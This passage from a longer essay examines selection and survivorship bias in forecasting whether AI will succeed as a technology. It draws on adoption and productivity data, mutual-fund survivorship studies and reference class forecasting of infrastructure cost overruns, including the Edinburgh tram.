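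A company can also increase its revenue by selling below cost. This doesn't seem to explain much of Anthropic's revenue, since its operating loss of $567 million was only about 3% of revenue and followed a profit of $974 million the quarter before. But Nolan also reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If demand stopped growing, some of that money could be wasted, which would make failure worse than never having tried.

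A test that few companies pass can still let through as many losers as winners, so its difficulty doesn't make it a good test. The most important number for judging it is the share of passers that later failed. Arguments based on the test lack that number, because nobody seems to have counted how many technologies reached comparable revenue and then faded, though it would be surprising if many failures had got this far.

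Whether AI passes the workplace test depends on how much use the test requires. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. Daily use was 44% in technology companies and 29% in finance, but between 8% and 17% in seven other industries. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, likewise finds that adoption is growing quickly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

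AI passes if the test is whether half of employees have tried it, but not if the test is whether half use it every week. A forecaster who chooses the test after seeing these figures can get whichever answer they like, which is another way of selecting on the outcome. It's safer to choose a test that existing records let us apply to earlier technologies, including some that failed.

The three tests also overlap. An accountant who pays for ChatGPT and uses it at the office counts toward all of them. In the invented example, if the same twenty losers pass all three tests, AI's chance of success is still 50% after the third. If only a quarter of the losers that pass one test also pass the next, barely one is left after the third, and the chance is about 94%. The true chance is presumably somewhere between, but closer to 50% than it would seem to someone who treats the three passes as separate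 pieces of evidence.

### The missing productivity boom

AI has not yet produced a clear rise in productivity across the economy, the evidence that matters most for a forecast of growth. As an example of such a rise, Frey (2026) notes in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* that American output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, before the boom faded.

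Productivity, measured as output per hour, was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In that quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. One quarter is weak evidence of a boom, because quarterly growth rates vary widely, and the bureau's first estimate for this one was 3.6%. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, which is well above the rate in the previous business cycle and almost exactly the average since 1947.

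It is also unclear whether AI caused the improvement. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly reflects things that happened before generative AI spread. Frey cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder, and by that measure productivity grew 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025. But *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") (冯, 2026) reports an interview in which the economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD sees no contribution from AI to total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and equipment don't explain. Mihov's remarks appeared in July, before the strong third-quarter figures came out.

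There are signs that AI is affecting productivity where one would look first. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that since generative AI arrived, productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. At organizations that have adopted AI, 65% of the employees Gallup surveyed in May said it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

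How much the missing productivity boom should lower a forecast for AI depends on how many winners had produced one at the same age. Suppose that, of the forty hypothetical technologies that passed the earlier test, only five of the twenty winners and none of the twenty losers had visibly raised productivity by the age AI is now. Fifteen winners and twenty losers would remain, so AI's chance of success would fall only from 50% to 43%. If fifteen of the winners had raised productivity by that age, the chance would fall to 20%.

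The history of steam and computers, whose gains came decades late, suggests the first case is closer to the truth. In that case the missing boom is weak evidence against AI, and skeptics who treat it as decisive are wrong. It isn't evidence for AI either, because in this example every technology that failed would also show no boom. People who cite the long delays of past winners sometimes overlook this and write as if delay were a good sign.

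### Slow technologies and unfinished ones

To use delays in this way, a forecaster has to know how long successful technologies usually take to succeed, and relying on a list of past successes leads to an underestimate. Technologies that have succeeded by today are disproportionately the fast ones, because the slow ones are censored, meaning that the data end before they succeed.

Suppose ten technologies came onto the market twenty years ago. Five have since reached half of all firms, after 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15 years. The other five are still spreading. Averaging only the finished cases gives ten years.

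The unfinished cases have each taken at least twenty years already. Even if all five finished tomorrow, the average delay across the ten cases would be at least (50 + 100) / 10 = 15 years. A better estimate has to allow for the time they still need. If we assume that a technology has the same chance of finishing every year, we can estimate that chance by dividing the number of finishes by the total years of waiting. Five finishes in 150 years is one every thirty years, so the estimated average delay is thirty years. This figure is rough, because real technologies don't have a constant chance of finishing, but it is three times the ten-year average for the finished cases alone.

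Some of the five may never finish, in which case the whole class has no meaningful average delay. A better summary is that half of the technologies finished within fifteen years, which is true whatever happens to the rest.

Data on real products have the same gap. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) measures how fast 18 products spread in the United States from launch to 10% of the market, from 10% to 30%, and from 30% to 50%. A product that stalled at 20% would have no speed for the last stage, so any average for that stage covers only products that reached 50%.

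Censoring can even create a trend where there is none. *Why, when, and how fast innovations are adopted* (2012) repeats the common observation that society adopts innovations faster than it used to. Suppose that half of all technologies have always taken ten years to spread and the other half thirty. Those launched in 1976 have all finished spreading by now, in an average of twenty years. Of those launched in 2006, only the fast half have finished, and their average is ten. A chart of finished cases would show adoption becoming twice as fast, although nothing had changed. Adoption may really have sped up, but such a chart can't establish it. Epoch AI's sample of household technologies has the same weakness.

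A forecaster can correct for censoring only if they know that the unfinished cases exist. *Semiparametric correction for endogenous truncation bias with Vox Populi based participation decision* (2019) contrasts censoring with truncation, where no information survives about the missing cases. In the example, truncation would mean having a list of five technologies and no idea that there had been ten. History books are probably closer to that list of five than to a full list. Studies of investment funds have dealt with truncation, the harder problem, by finding the missing funds.

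Counting unfinished cases, such as AI in 1990, as failures can also distort the estimated chance of success, this time by making it too low. Suppose ten of the eighty "losers" among the hundred technologies were merely slow and will eventually succeed. The true success rate is then 30%, not the 20% the forecaster estimated.

A forecaster who infers from quick successes that gains arrive within ten years will expect too much from AI at first, and may then take an ordinary delay as proof that AI has failed.

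### When past winners are too modest a comparison

The examples so far assume that AI, if it succeeds, will have about as large an effect as earlier successful technologies. Its effect could be much larger, in which case a reference class of ordinary successes would give a forecast that is too low.

*What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) recalls the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". The fax machine was a success, and offices everywhere bought one, but it was too small a success to compare with the internet. By Smith's account, America was already well into a productivity boom driven by information technology.

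For AI the gap could be far larger. Karnofsky considers systems that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, and such systems might raise that to 100% or more. Electricity and the internet did nothing like this, so averaging their effects could not reveal the possibility. There is some evidence for the mechanism. Carollo and colleagues observe that AI already appears to be speeding up research, and cite OpenAI's recent work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

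A small chance of a huge effect can outweigh everything else in the calculation. The earlier forecast of 0.5 points came from a 50% chance of adding one point. If AI instead has a 50% chance of adding nothing, a 45% chance of adding one point and a 5% chance of adding twenty, the expected effect is 0.45 + 1.0 = 1.45 points. This is higher than the winners-only forecast of 1.0, which had looked far too optimistic. If the chance of adding twenty points is only 1%, and the other 4% moves to the one-point outcome, the expected effect drops to 0.69 points.

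Neither the 5% nor the 1% comes from the reference class, and we can't learn from past technologies which is closer. A forecaster has to argue for a number from what AI systems can do and how research works, so the forecast will depend mostly on that argument. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, and rejects the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. One extra percentage point would be a respectable gain from an ordinary successful technology. Karnofsky replies to this sort of forecast that the last two centuries of steady growth are also a selected period, and that growth has mostly accelerated over the much longer record. But he grants that the steady growth is a reason to doubt very early dates (2036 or before).

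Current productivity figures can't settle this, because they measure what AI has done so far and the disagreement is about systems that could take over research altogether. But they make Furman's forecast look reasonable for the next few years. For longer forecasts, it seems best to state the chance of a very large effect separately, with the reasons for it, so that readers who reject those reasons can see what the historical cases alone support.

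## How do studies of investment funds correct for the funds that disappeared?

A mutual fund pools money from many investors and buys shares or other assets for them. Anyone who studies these funds' performance has the same problem as the analyst whose ministry threw away its files on abandoned textbooks. When a fund does badly for some time, its management company often merges it into a healthier fund, or liquidates it by selling its assets and paying out the investors. The fund's poor record then tends to disappear too, as the financial writer Wiles (1993) observed in *Laggards Fall in a Kind of Financial Darwinism*. Some fund databases covered only funds still in business, so they left out a closed fund's whole history, including its good years.

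Leaving out funds that disappeared can reverse a study's conclusion. *Mutual-Fund Math Puts A Sheen on Returns* reports that over one five-year period, 60% of surviving American funds that invested in large companies beat the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares. When the analysts included funds that had merged or closed, fewer than half had beaten it.

Researchers could fill in much of the missing American data because printed directories, magazines and newspapers had listed the closed funds while they were still operating. This is harder elsewhere, and in Britain researchers rarely have consistent and reliable data on closed funds, according to *Survivorship bias and comparability of UK open-ended fund databases*.

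### Following every fund from 1976

In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) started from a list printed before anyone knew which funds would last. They took the funds that existed at the end of 1976 and followed each one forward, whatever happened to it. Researchers call such a group a cohort, meaning all the cases that met an inclusion rule at one date.

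The same three economists describe the procedure further in *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 2001). They took their list from the 1977 edition of Wiesenberger's *Investment Companies*, an annual directory. They included the 207 funds that gave "common stock" as their objective and held at least $15 million, then removed 19 that were closed to new investors, open only to certain people or tied to annuities. None of these exclusions depended on a fund's later performance. Of the remaining 188 funds, 42 had merged into other funds by the end of 1993, and none had liquidated.

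For each of the 42, the economists asked the management company for the exact date and terms of the merger. They needed the terms because an investor in a merged fund receives shares in another fund rather than losing everything. Suppose an investor put $100 into Fund A at the end of 1976, and the investment was worth $80 when A merged into Fund B in 1984. If the terms gave the investor $80 worth of B's shares, and B then grew by 50% by the end of 1993, the investor finished with $120, so Fund A's record is a gain of 20% over seventeen years. If the terms gave only $76 worth of shares, the investor finished with $114. A study of only surviving funds would include B but leave out A.

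Elton and colleagues call this approach "follow the money". It is harder to apply when a fund is liquidated, because nobody knows what the investors did with their cash. The IAA Active Managers Council, a trade body for fund managers, describes an alternative in *Rethinking Survivorship Bias in Active/Passive Comparisons*. The researcher assumes that money from a closed product spreads equally over all the products available at the time. This method comes from *Picking Through the Alpha Graveyard* (Allen, Cliff and Meerschaert, 2018).

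The merged funds had done much worse than the survivors. Elton and colleagues measured performance by alpha, which is a fund's return minus what an investor could have earned by taking the same market risks without the manager. Alpha was about -0.1 percentage points a year for surviving funds and -2.9 for the others. They estimated that leaving out the funds that disappeared overstated average performance by about 0.9 points a year. In the later paper they gave a range of 0.4 to 1 point, depending on how many years a study covers.

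An error of 0.9 points is large in this field. The average fund trails its benchmark by only about 0.7 points a year, so a study that includes only survivors can make the average manager look skilled. Even a one-point difference adds up over time. Over twenty years, $100 grows to $466 at 8% a year and to $560 at 9%.

### Why the estimates differ

Other economists found different figures for the same bias. *Returns from Investing in Equity Mutual Funds 1971 to 1991* (Malkiel 1995) used data on all the equity funds that existed in each year and estimated 1.4 points a year. *Performance Persistence* (Brown and Goetzmann 1995) estimated 0.8 points. Carhart (1997) compares these studies in a draft of *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, and the comparison explains much of the spread.

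Fees account for much of the bias. Funds that disappeared charged about 23% more than the average fund, and Malkiel attributed about 1 point of the 1.4-point bias to expenses. Two studies used the shares that funds held to calculate returns before fees, and found a bias of only about 0.2 points.

The studies also covered different funds. Elton and colleagues left out funds with less than $15 million. Funds that disappeared were on average less than a third of the usual size, and those that liquidated were a twentieth, so their figure may miss some of the worst performers. Brown and Goetzmann included small funds but took annual returns from the Wiesenberger directory, where reporting was voluntary and infrequent. Carhart thinks this probably made returns look somewhat better than they were. If failing funds were the most likely to stop reporting, voluntary reporting would also have made the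 bias look smaller.

A more recent estimate, 0.6 percentage points a year, lies within the same range. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, published by the fund company Dimensional, reports a median alpha of -0.84% a year for surviving American funds from 1991 to 2020, and -1.44% with the closed funds included. The bias runs in the same direction in all these studies, but its size depends on which funds a study includes and how it measures their returns, so a researcher can't simply subtract one study's figure from another study's results.

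### Longer records and larger errors

The most thorough of these studies is *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, the final version of Carhart's paper, published in 2002 with Carpenter and two other co-authors. It covers all 2,071 known American funds that held a diversified portfolio of shares between January 1962 and December 1995. By the end of that period, 725 of them, more than a third, had disappeared, including 417 that had merged and 258 that had liquidated. The funds that disappeared had lagged the survivors by about 4% a year, and the liquidated ones had done worst.

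Some funds disappeared for reasons other than poor performance. Carhart's draft mentions sixteen funds that let investors exchange shares without immediately paying tax. Their performance had not been unusually bad, but they vanished in 1967 when Congress closed the loophole. Such cases were too few to change the overall result. Over the full 34 years, the surviving funds beat the stock market by 0.5 percentage points a year, while all funds together trailed it by 0.6.

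Carhart and colleagues then measured how the bias depends on the length of the record. They considered every sample a researcher could have collected from the funds in business at the time, such as five years of data gathered in 1972 or ten years in 1985. For each sample, they compared the average return of the surviving funds with the average for all funds.

| Length of record | Average overstatement (percentage points a year) |
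|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.07 |
| 5 years | 0.37 |
| 10 years | 0.66 |
| 15 years | 0.85 |
| 20 years | 0.94 |
| 34 years | 1.06 |

Carhart and colleagues explain the growth of the bias over longer periods by the way funds die. Management companies usually close a fund after several poor years, not after one. These samples also include funds that opened later, unlike the 1976 cohort, which admits no new funds and in which the bias grows because more funds die over a longer period.

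A small example shows why this matters. Suppose that a fund is equally likely to have a good or a bad year, and that it closes after two bad years in a row. Three years can then go in eight equally likely ways. Three of the eight include two bad years in a row (bad-bad-good, good-bad-bad and bad-bad-bad), so those funds close. Five histories survive:

- good, good, good
- good, good, bad
- good, bad, good
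- bad, good, good
- bad, good, bad

The true share of good results is one half in each of the three years, but among the survivors it is three in five for the first and third years and four in five for the middle year. The middle year looks best because the closing rule applied to it twice, once with the year before and once with the year after.

In a longer record most years are middle years, so the average overstatement is larger. In the table it levels off after about fifteen years, once nearly all the years are middle years. If funds closed after any single bad year, each year would be tested once, and the length of the record would make no difference. In a simulation that matched the rate at which real funds disappear, a one-year rule gave a bias of 0.40 points for records of any length. A five-year rule gave 0.20 points for one-year records and 0.66 for thirty-year records.

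Real funds seem to close after long spells of poor performance. Carhart found that 62% of the funds that disappeared ranked in the bottom half of all funds over their last twelve months, and almost 80% did over their last five years. The bias does not necessarily grow with the length of the record. Carhart and colleagues describe exceptions, such as an industry whose early years contain only new funds, but these barely mattered in their simulations.

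### Requiring survival without meaning to

Even with complete data, a researcher can reintroduce survivorship bias by how they select funds. Carhart and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. End-of-sample conditioning means including only funds that still exist when the data end. The commercial database Morningstar OnDisc did this when it gave returns back to January 1976 for surviving funds only. Look-ahead conditioning means including only funds that survived for some minimum time after a starting date. A researcher does this if they study how funds performed over the five years after winning an award and drop any fund without five years of returns.

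Look-ahead conditioning is easy to miss because it often looks like a reasonable requirement for enough data. Filippucci and colleagues' comparison of technologies ten years after their breakthroughs has the same structure, because it would probably leave out a technology that people abandoned in its sixth year.

Requiring funds to survive can also hide real patterns. Carhart and colleagues ranked funds by their alpha over three years and compared the top tenth with the bottom tenth over the following year. With all funds included, the top group earned 0.36 percentage points a month more. When they kept only funds that lasted until the end of 1995, the gap shrank to 0.19. Many funds that kept doing badly had disappeared, so the poor performers left in the data were disproportionately those that recovered. Requiring funds to survive only the look-ahead period reduced the gap much less, to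 0.34.

### The Heckman correction

Sometimes a researcher knows which funds disappeared and what they were like beforehand, but not how they performed afterward. In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman developed a standard two-step correction for such gaps.

The researcher first estimates each fund's chance of survival from things known at the start, such as its size, fees and past returns. A large, cheap fund with a good record was likely to survive anyway, but a small, expensive fund with a bad record probably needed an unusually good run to survive, so its later returns are a poor guide to how similar funds did. The researcher then adds a term for this presumed good luck to the equation being studied, such as one relating returns to fees. If the term captures the luck correctly, the rest of the equation should show the relationship that holds for all funds.

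Carhart and colleagues could test the correction because they had data on the funds that disappeared, which are normally missing. In the full sample, each extra percentage point of annual fees was associated with a return about 1.15 points lower, after allowing for fund size, past returns and other traits. Among funds that survived the next five years, the difference was only 0.44 points. Expensive funds had presumably needed better returns to survive, which made high fees look less harmful. The correction raised the estimate to 0.71 points, still well below the full-sample figure.

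In a simpler equation that included only fees, the correction made the error larger. The figure was 1.14 points for the full sample, 0.85 for the survivors, and 0.72 after the correction.

This happened because the simpler equation left out past returns. Funds that had done well were more likely to survive and also more likely to keep doing well, so the term for luck picked up some of the effect of past returns and took the wrong sign. Carhart and colleagues warn that such mistakes in specifying the equation may be a serious concern for anyone who uses the correction. A researcher who had only the survivors would probably not have noticed the error, because the corrected figure looks plausible. Nobody has a good model of what makes technologies survive, so searching for the missing cases seems much safer than estimating their effect.

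### Gaps in a complete list

A database can list every fund that ever existed and still lack the returns of those that failed. The Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP) at the University of Chicago put "Survivor Bias Free" in the title of its mutual fund database. Elton and colleagues checked it in 2001 against the funds they had traced from 1976. The database included all of those funds but had no monthly returns for many of the small ones. Elton and colleagues call the resulting error omission bias.

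Of 342 funds that existed at the end of 1976, 125 (37%) later merged or liquidated. Only 281 of the 342 had complete monthly returns, and 66 of those (23%) disappeared. Another 51 had no monthly returns, and 50 of them had merged or liquidated. A researcher who used the monthly returns and assumed the database was complete would therefore have missed almost half of the funds that disappeared.

To estimate the effect on performance, Elton and colleagues applied the alphas they had already measured among larger funds. The average alpha was -0.77% a year for the 281 funds with full data and -1.13% for all 342. The difference of 0.36 percentage points is about 40% of the ordinary survivorship bias they had estimated before. This estimate assumes that small funds did as well as larger ones that met the same fate, which may overstate the small funds' performance.

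The gap arose because data vendors got their monthly returns from the Nasdaq exchange, which listed only funds with more than $15 million or at least 1,000 investors. Elton and colleagues therefore suggest studying only funds that were above $15 million at the start of the period. This doesn't reintroduce the bias, because a researcher can observe a fund's size before its performance. The researcher can state that the results apply only to larger funds.

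Carhart and colleagues' data are nearly identical to CRSP's, so the problem affects their results too. They had no returns for 53 of the funds that disappeared, often because the funds were too small for any published source to cover. They conclude that their comparison probably understates the bias.

### Funds that closed because of bad luck

Adding the closed funds back can create an error in the other direction. In *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, Linnainmaa (2010) points out that some funds close because their managers were unlucky. Those managers' luck would probably have evened out if the funds had stayed open. Lucky managers, however, stay in business, so their luck has time to even out.

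Suppose 100 fund managers have no skill, and each year every fund is equally likely to beat the market by 2 points or trail it by 2. Fifty funds have a bad first year and close. The other fifty continue for a second year, in which half do well and half do badly. The fifty closed funds average -2, the twenty-five with two good years average +2, and the twenty-five with one good year and one bad year average 0. The average across all 100 funds is -0.5, so the managers appear to have negative skill although their true skill is zero.

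The funds in this example operated for 150 years in total, 75 good and 75 bad, so their average return over those years is zero. The error appears only when the researcher averages each fund's returns first and then averages across funds, which gives a fund that closed after one year as much weight as one that lasted two.

Linnainmaa estimated the size of this error by modeling how funds close and fitting the model to data on 2,599 American funds that started in 1984 or later. In the model, the average manager's true alpha was 0.05% a year, but the average alpha estimated from the funds' records was -0.71%. The gap of 0.76 points is about as large as the ordinary survivorship bias. Other ways of adjusting for risk gave gaps of 0.83 to 0.85 points. These figures depend on the model, because nobody can observe how a closed fund would have done if it had stayed open.

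Whether to correct for bad luck depends on what the researcher wants to know. Linnainmaa says the bias matters for judging managers' skill but doesn't affect estimates of the returns that were available to investors, since investors in unlucky funds did lose money.

A dispute over success rates also concerns whether to count funds that disappeared. The research firm Morningstar publishes a scorecard that starts with every fund in a category and counts how many both survived and beat the average passive fund. Passive funds follow an index instead of picking shares. In one category of funds that invest in smaller American companies, out of every 1,000 that existed at the start of a twenty-year period ending in 2019, 505 survived and 355 of those succeeded, a success rate of 35.5%. Counting only the survivors would give 355 out of 505, or 70.3%.

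The IAA Active Managers Council argues that the 35.5% rate is unfair to the managers. Half of the passive funds in the category also closed during those twenty years, and bad share picks can't have been the reason. Funds can close because of poor marketing or because two management companies merge. The council proposes counting half of the 495 closed funds as successes, which raises the rate to 60.3%.

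The evidence from passive funds is a good reason to doubt that every closure reflects a lack of skill, but the proposed adjustment goes too far. It counts every fund that closed for reasons unrelated to skill as a success, though some might not have beaten the passive average. Leaving those funds out instead gives a rate of 355 out of 752.5, or 47%. For someone who wanted to know, at the start, how likely a fund was to last twenty years and beat the passive average, the right figure is still 35.5%.

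### From funds to technologies

To apply these methods to technologies, a forecaster would begin with a dated list, such as an old trade directory or a magazine's survey of new inventions, and then find out what happened to every entry, including the forgotten ones. The list doesn't have to be complete. Wiesenberger's directory was useful because the people who compiled it could not have known which funds would last, and an old list of inventions has the same advantage.

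Some technologies will have merged into others. Electronic personal organizers, which stored people's calendars and addresses, have largely disappeared as separate devices because smartphones took over their functions. The equivalent of following the money is to follow the users and what they did with the device. Carrying an electronic calendar became nearly universal even if the organizer's maker failed, so the result depends on what counts as a case, as it did with eToys and the internet. The same question would arise for a forecast about AI if office software absorbed today's chatbots.

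Other technologies end without a successor, as liquidated funds do. They stay in the reference class, along with whatever they achieved before they ended. Their end can be hard to date, though. A fund's merger or liquidation usually has a date on record because investors have to approve it, but a technology may lose its users gradually and keep a few for decades.

For many entries the forecaster will find no figures. The CRSP data suggest that these are mostly failures, so dropping them is risky. Suppose a list has 100 technologies, of which 20 succeeded, 50 failed and 30 left no trace. Dropping the 30 gives a success rate of 29%. Counting them all as failures gives 20% and counting them all as successes gives 50%, so the true rate must lie in that range. It is probably much closer to 20%, since 50 of the 51 small funds without return data had disappeared.

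Linnainmaa's argument also applies to inventions. An invention may fail because its backers ran out of money during a recession, and anyone judging whether the idea was good should allow for that. But a forecast of whether a new technology will come into wide use should still count the failure, because the new technology can be unlucky too.

Technologies, unlike funds, have no common measure of results. Every fund, including those that closed, has a percentage return for each year it operated, so a researcher can average thousands of them. The share of people who use a technology is a poor equivalent, because a heart pacemaker that 1% of people use may have reached nearly everyone who needs one, while a social network that 1% of people use has probably failed. A forecaster therefore has to decide what counts as success for each kind of technology.

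For the same reason, the estimate of about 1 point a year doesn't carry over to technologies. Most funds own similar assets, and even a fund that trails the others by 4% a year keeps most of its investors' money. A failed technology may leave nothing behind, so the error could be far larger.

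## How does reference class forecasting work for large projects, and is its own data selected?

Large projects, unlike technologies, have a common measure of results. A forecaster can compare hundreds of bridges, railways and computer systems by dividing each one's final cost by its estimated cost. Reference class forecasting uses these ratios to correct a new project's estimate, based on the distribution of outcomes for similar past projects. The British government has required it for large transport schemes since 2004, so there is a record of how this form of the outside view works in practice. But the data come almost entirely from projects that were approved and finished.

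### Three steps and two biases

Flyvbjerg gives the method three steps:

1. Identify a class of similar past projects.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, such as the share of projects that overran by 10%, by 20% and so on.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

The last step leaves room for judgment. In the longer version described in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), planners first guess where their project will fall in the distribution. They then move the guess toward the class average, because such guesses tend to be too optimistic. How far they move it depends on how well similar guesses have predicted results before:

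corrected forecast = class average + r × (guess − class average)

Here r measures how accurate past guesses were, from 0 for worthless to 1 for perfect. If the average overrun in the class is 30%, the planners expect 10%, and r is 0.2, the corrected forecast is 30 + 0.2 × (10 − 30) = 26%.

Flyvbjerg wants the method to bypass two biases. Optimism bias is an honest tendency to expect better results than experience warrants. Strategic misrepresentation is lying about costs or benefits to get a project approved, as city managers may do when they compete for national funds. Both biases affect the gap between estimates and final costs, so a forecaster can use that gap to correct for them without knowing which one caused it. But a manager who wants a low figure has no reason to use the method, so Flyvbjerg recommends independent reviews and says governments should consider even criminal penalties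 for people who consistently produce misleading forecasts.

### The British uplifts and the Edinburgh tram

*Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) turned past cost overruns into "uplifts" for the UK Department for Transport. An uplift is a percentage that planners add to a cost estimate. Half of the rail projects in the class had overrun by about 40% or less, so adding 40% gives a new rail project an even chance of staying within budget. Adding 57% gives it an 80% chance.

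| Class (number of projects) | Uplift for a 50% chance | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads (172) | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels (34) | 23% | 55% |
| Rail (46) | 40% | 57% |

A funder with many projects can use the lower uplift, since savings on one may pay for overruns on another. A city that builds a single line, with no other money to fall back on, needs the higher one. (A worked example in the guidance gets this wrong. It raises a £300 million metro budget to £504 million for an 80% chance, but a 57% uplift gives £471 million. The larger figure matches the 68% uplift that Flyvbjerg gives elsewhere for a 90% chance.)

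The first recorded use came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plans for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 for the Scottish Parliament. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, about £320 million in all. Arup applied the rail uplifts to the base cost:

- for a 50% chance of staying within budget, £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million
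- for an 80% chance, £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million

By these figures, the promoter's budget had less than an even chance of being enough. Arup thought even £400 million was probably too low, because the uplifts assume a project ready for a final decision and Line 2 was at a much earlier stage.

The tramway that opened in 2014 cost £776 million, nearly twice Arup's higher figure, but its route differed from the planned Line 2. The city had combined parts of two lines into one route from the airport to Newhaven, on the coast, and then stopped it short in the city center as costs rose. The planned branch to Newbridge never opened. The £776 million also includes years of inflation, which the uplifts leave out. Arup was clearly right that the promoter was too optimistic. But this one project can't show whether the 80% figure was sound, because one project in five should exceed such a budget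 even when the forecaster forecasts correctly.

### What happened when the class grew

The rail uplifts were originally based on 46 projects, only three of them British. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) expanded the class to 355 projects, 18 of them British. The uplift needed for an 80% chance of staying within budget rose only from 57% to 60%, but the uplift for an even chance fell from 40% to 19%.

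With the new figures, Line 2 would have needed £303 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £408 million for an 80% chance. The promoter's £320 million, which had looked too low in 2004, would have had slightly better than even odds. A change in how analysts measured overruns doesn't easily explain this, because the 2020 analysts removed contingency allowances from the original estimates, which makes overruns look larger. More likely, the original 46 projects were too few or too unusual to give a reliable estimate of the median overrun.

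The update also covers estimates made earlier in planning. At the earliest business case, a rail project needs an uplift of 121% for an 80% chance of staying within budget, which would have put Line 2 at £564 million. The uplift for an even chance is 19% at every stage. The analysts suggest that planners of a typical project barely revise their first estimate, while a minority of projects later change greatly in scope.

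These early-stage figures deserve less trust than figures based on this many projects usually would. The 80% uplift is exactly 61 points higher at the earliest business case than at the final one for rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, and buildings. Separate measurements would be unlikely to match exactly, so the analysts presumably estimated the effect of stage once and added it to every class.

The new data on 5,303 IT projects show why a forecaster needs the whole distribution. The average overrun was 42% because a minority of projects went far over budget. The median project came in exactly on budget, so a forecast based only on the typical project would miss the risk of a large overrun.

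### How similar, and how many?

Under the 2004 guidance, a class needed at least ten projects. The analysts who worked on the UK government's update consider fewer than 20 too few, and 20 to 30 similar projects enough for useful conclusions.

For roads, the analysts had 202 British projects and recommended using only those, which lowers the 80% uplift from 47% to 37%. For bridges and tunnels, they had only six British projects. All six had overrun, by a median of 51%, compared with 20% in the international class. They found no statistically significant difference and recommended the international figures. That choice is defensible, but a test on six projects could easily miss a real difference.

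Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) review 61 articles on the method in *Reference class forecasting*. One of these articles tested it on 52 real projects and found that forecasts became more accurate as the projects in a class shared more features, but less reliable as the classes shrank. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) describes the same tradeoff for companies. It also describes how to settle the tradeoff with evidence, by choosing classes with a fixed procedure and checking the resulting forecasts against historical data, in this case from 1950 to 2019.

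Even projects with the same label can be grouped in several ways. The May 2026 blog post *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define "Similar"* regrouped American transit projects by track length, number of stations, share of track underground and type of train, instead of by labels such as "light rail", and the uplifts changed. It kept costs and delays out of the grouping, which avoids selecting on the outcome. The result shows that the choice of class matters, but not which grouping gives better forecasts. The post sensibly recommends that planners justify their definition of similarity and report how the uplift changes under other definitions.

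### Does the method improve forecasts?

Most published tests favor the method. Cantarelli and colleagues report that it improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey, especially before the design was complete, but that other statistical methods did better once there was a detailed design. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found the method more accurate than two standard techniques, most of all when the reference class contained only projects from the same company. The strength of this evidence is unclear because the UK update describes the comparison as covering 56 projects, while Cantarelli and colleagues describe it as covering one.

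Reference class forecasting doesn't always have a clear advantage. Iceland's road authority had little to gain from it, because its estimates were already fairly accurate. In Saudi Arabia, a model built on the causes of past overruns did better than reference class forecasting. In a study of 57 dams financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain. A more accurate cost estimate doesn't guarantee better decisions if the benefits of good projects were also underestimated.

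Most of these tests apply the method to finished projects, to see what it would have predicted. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, instead examined 39 large British transport projects that the government approved after adopting the method. They overran by 5% on average, compared with 38% for 50 large public projects in an earlier review for the Treasury. About 62% of the newer projects stayed within budget, against a target of 50%. In the United States, which didn't use the method, only 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget, although their budgets were supposed to give them a 70% chance of doing so.

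This evidence is encouraging, but the fall from 38% to 5% overstates what the method achieved. The earlier review covered different projects, and 35 of Park's 39 were roads, which tend to overrun less than railways. Park also measured overruns against budgets that included contingency allowances, which accounts for part of the fall. If a project costs 38% more than its base estimate, adding the standard 15% road uplift to the budget cuts the measured overrun to 1.38 / 1.15 − 1 = 20%, even though the project costs the same. Uplifts are meant to help funders know the bill in advance, so a smaller measured overrun doesn't necessarily mean cheaper construction.

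A larger budget may make construction more expensive. Flyvbjerg acknowledges an industry saying that reserves get spent because they are there. If that happens, costs rise while measured overruns fall, so the waste would look like a success in a study of overruns.

The 62% success rate is also hard to interpret. If each project had a 50% chance of success, a result at least this good would occur by luck about one time in ten. Flyvbjerg's 2006 paper gives 80% as the level of certainty the department usually wanted for large local transport schemes, and 62% would be disappointing for any budgets set at that level.

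### Honest estimates that still overrun

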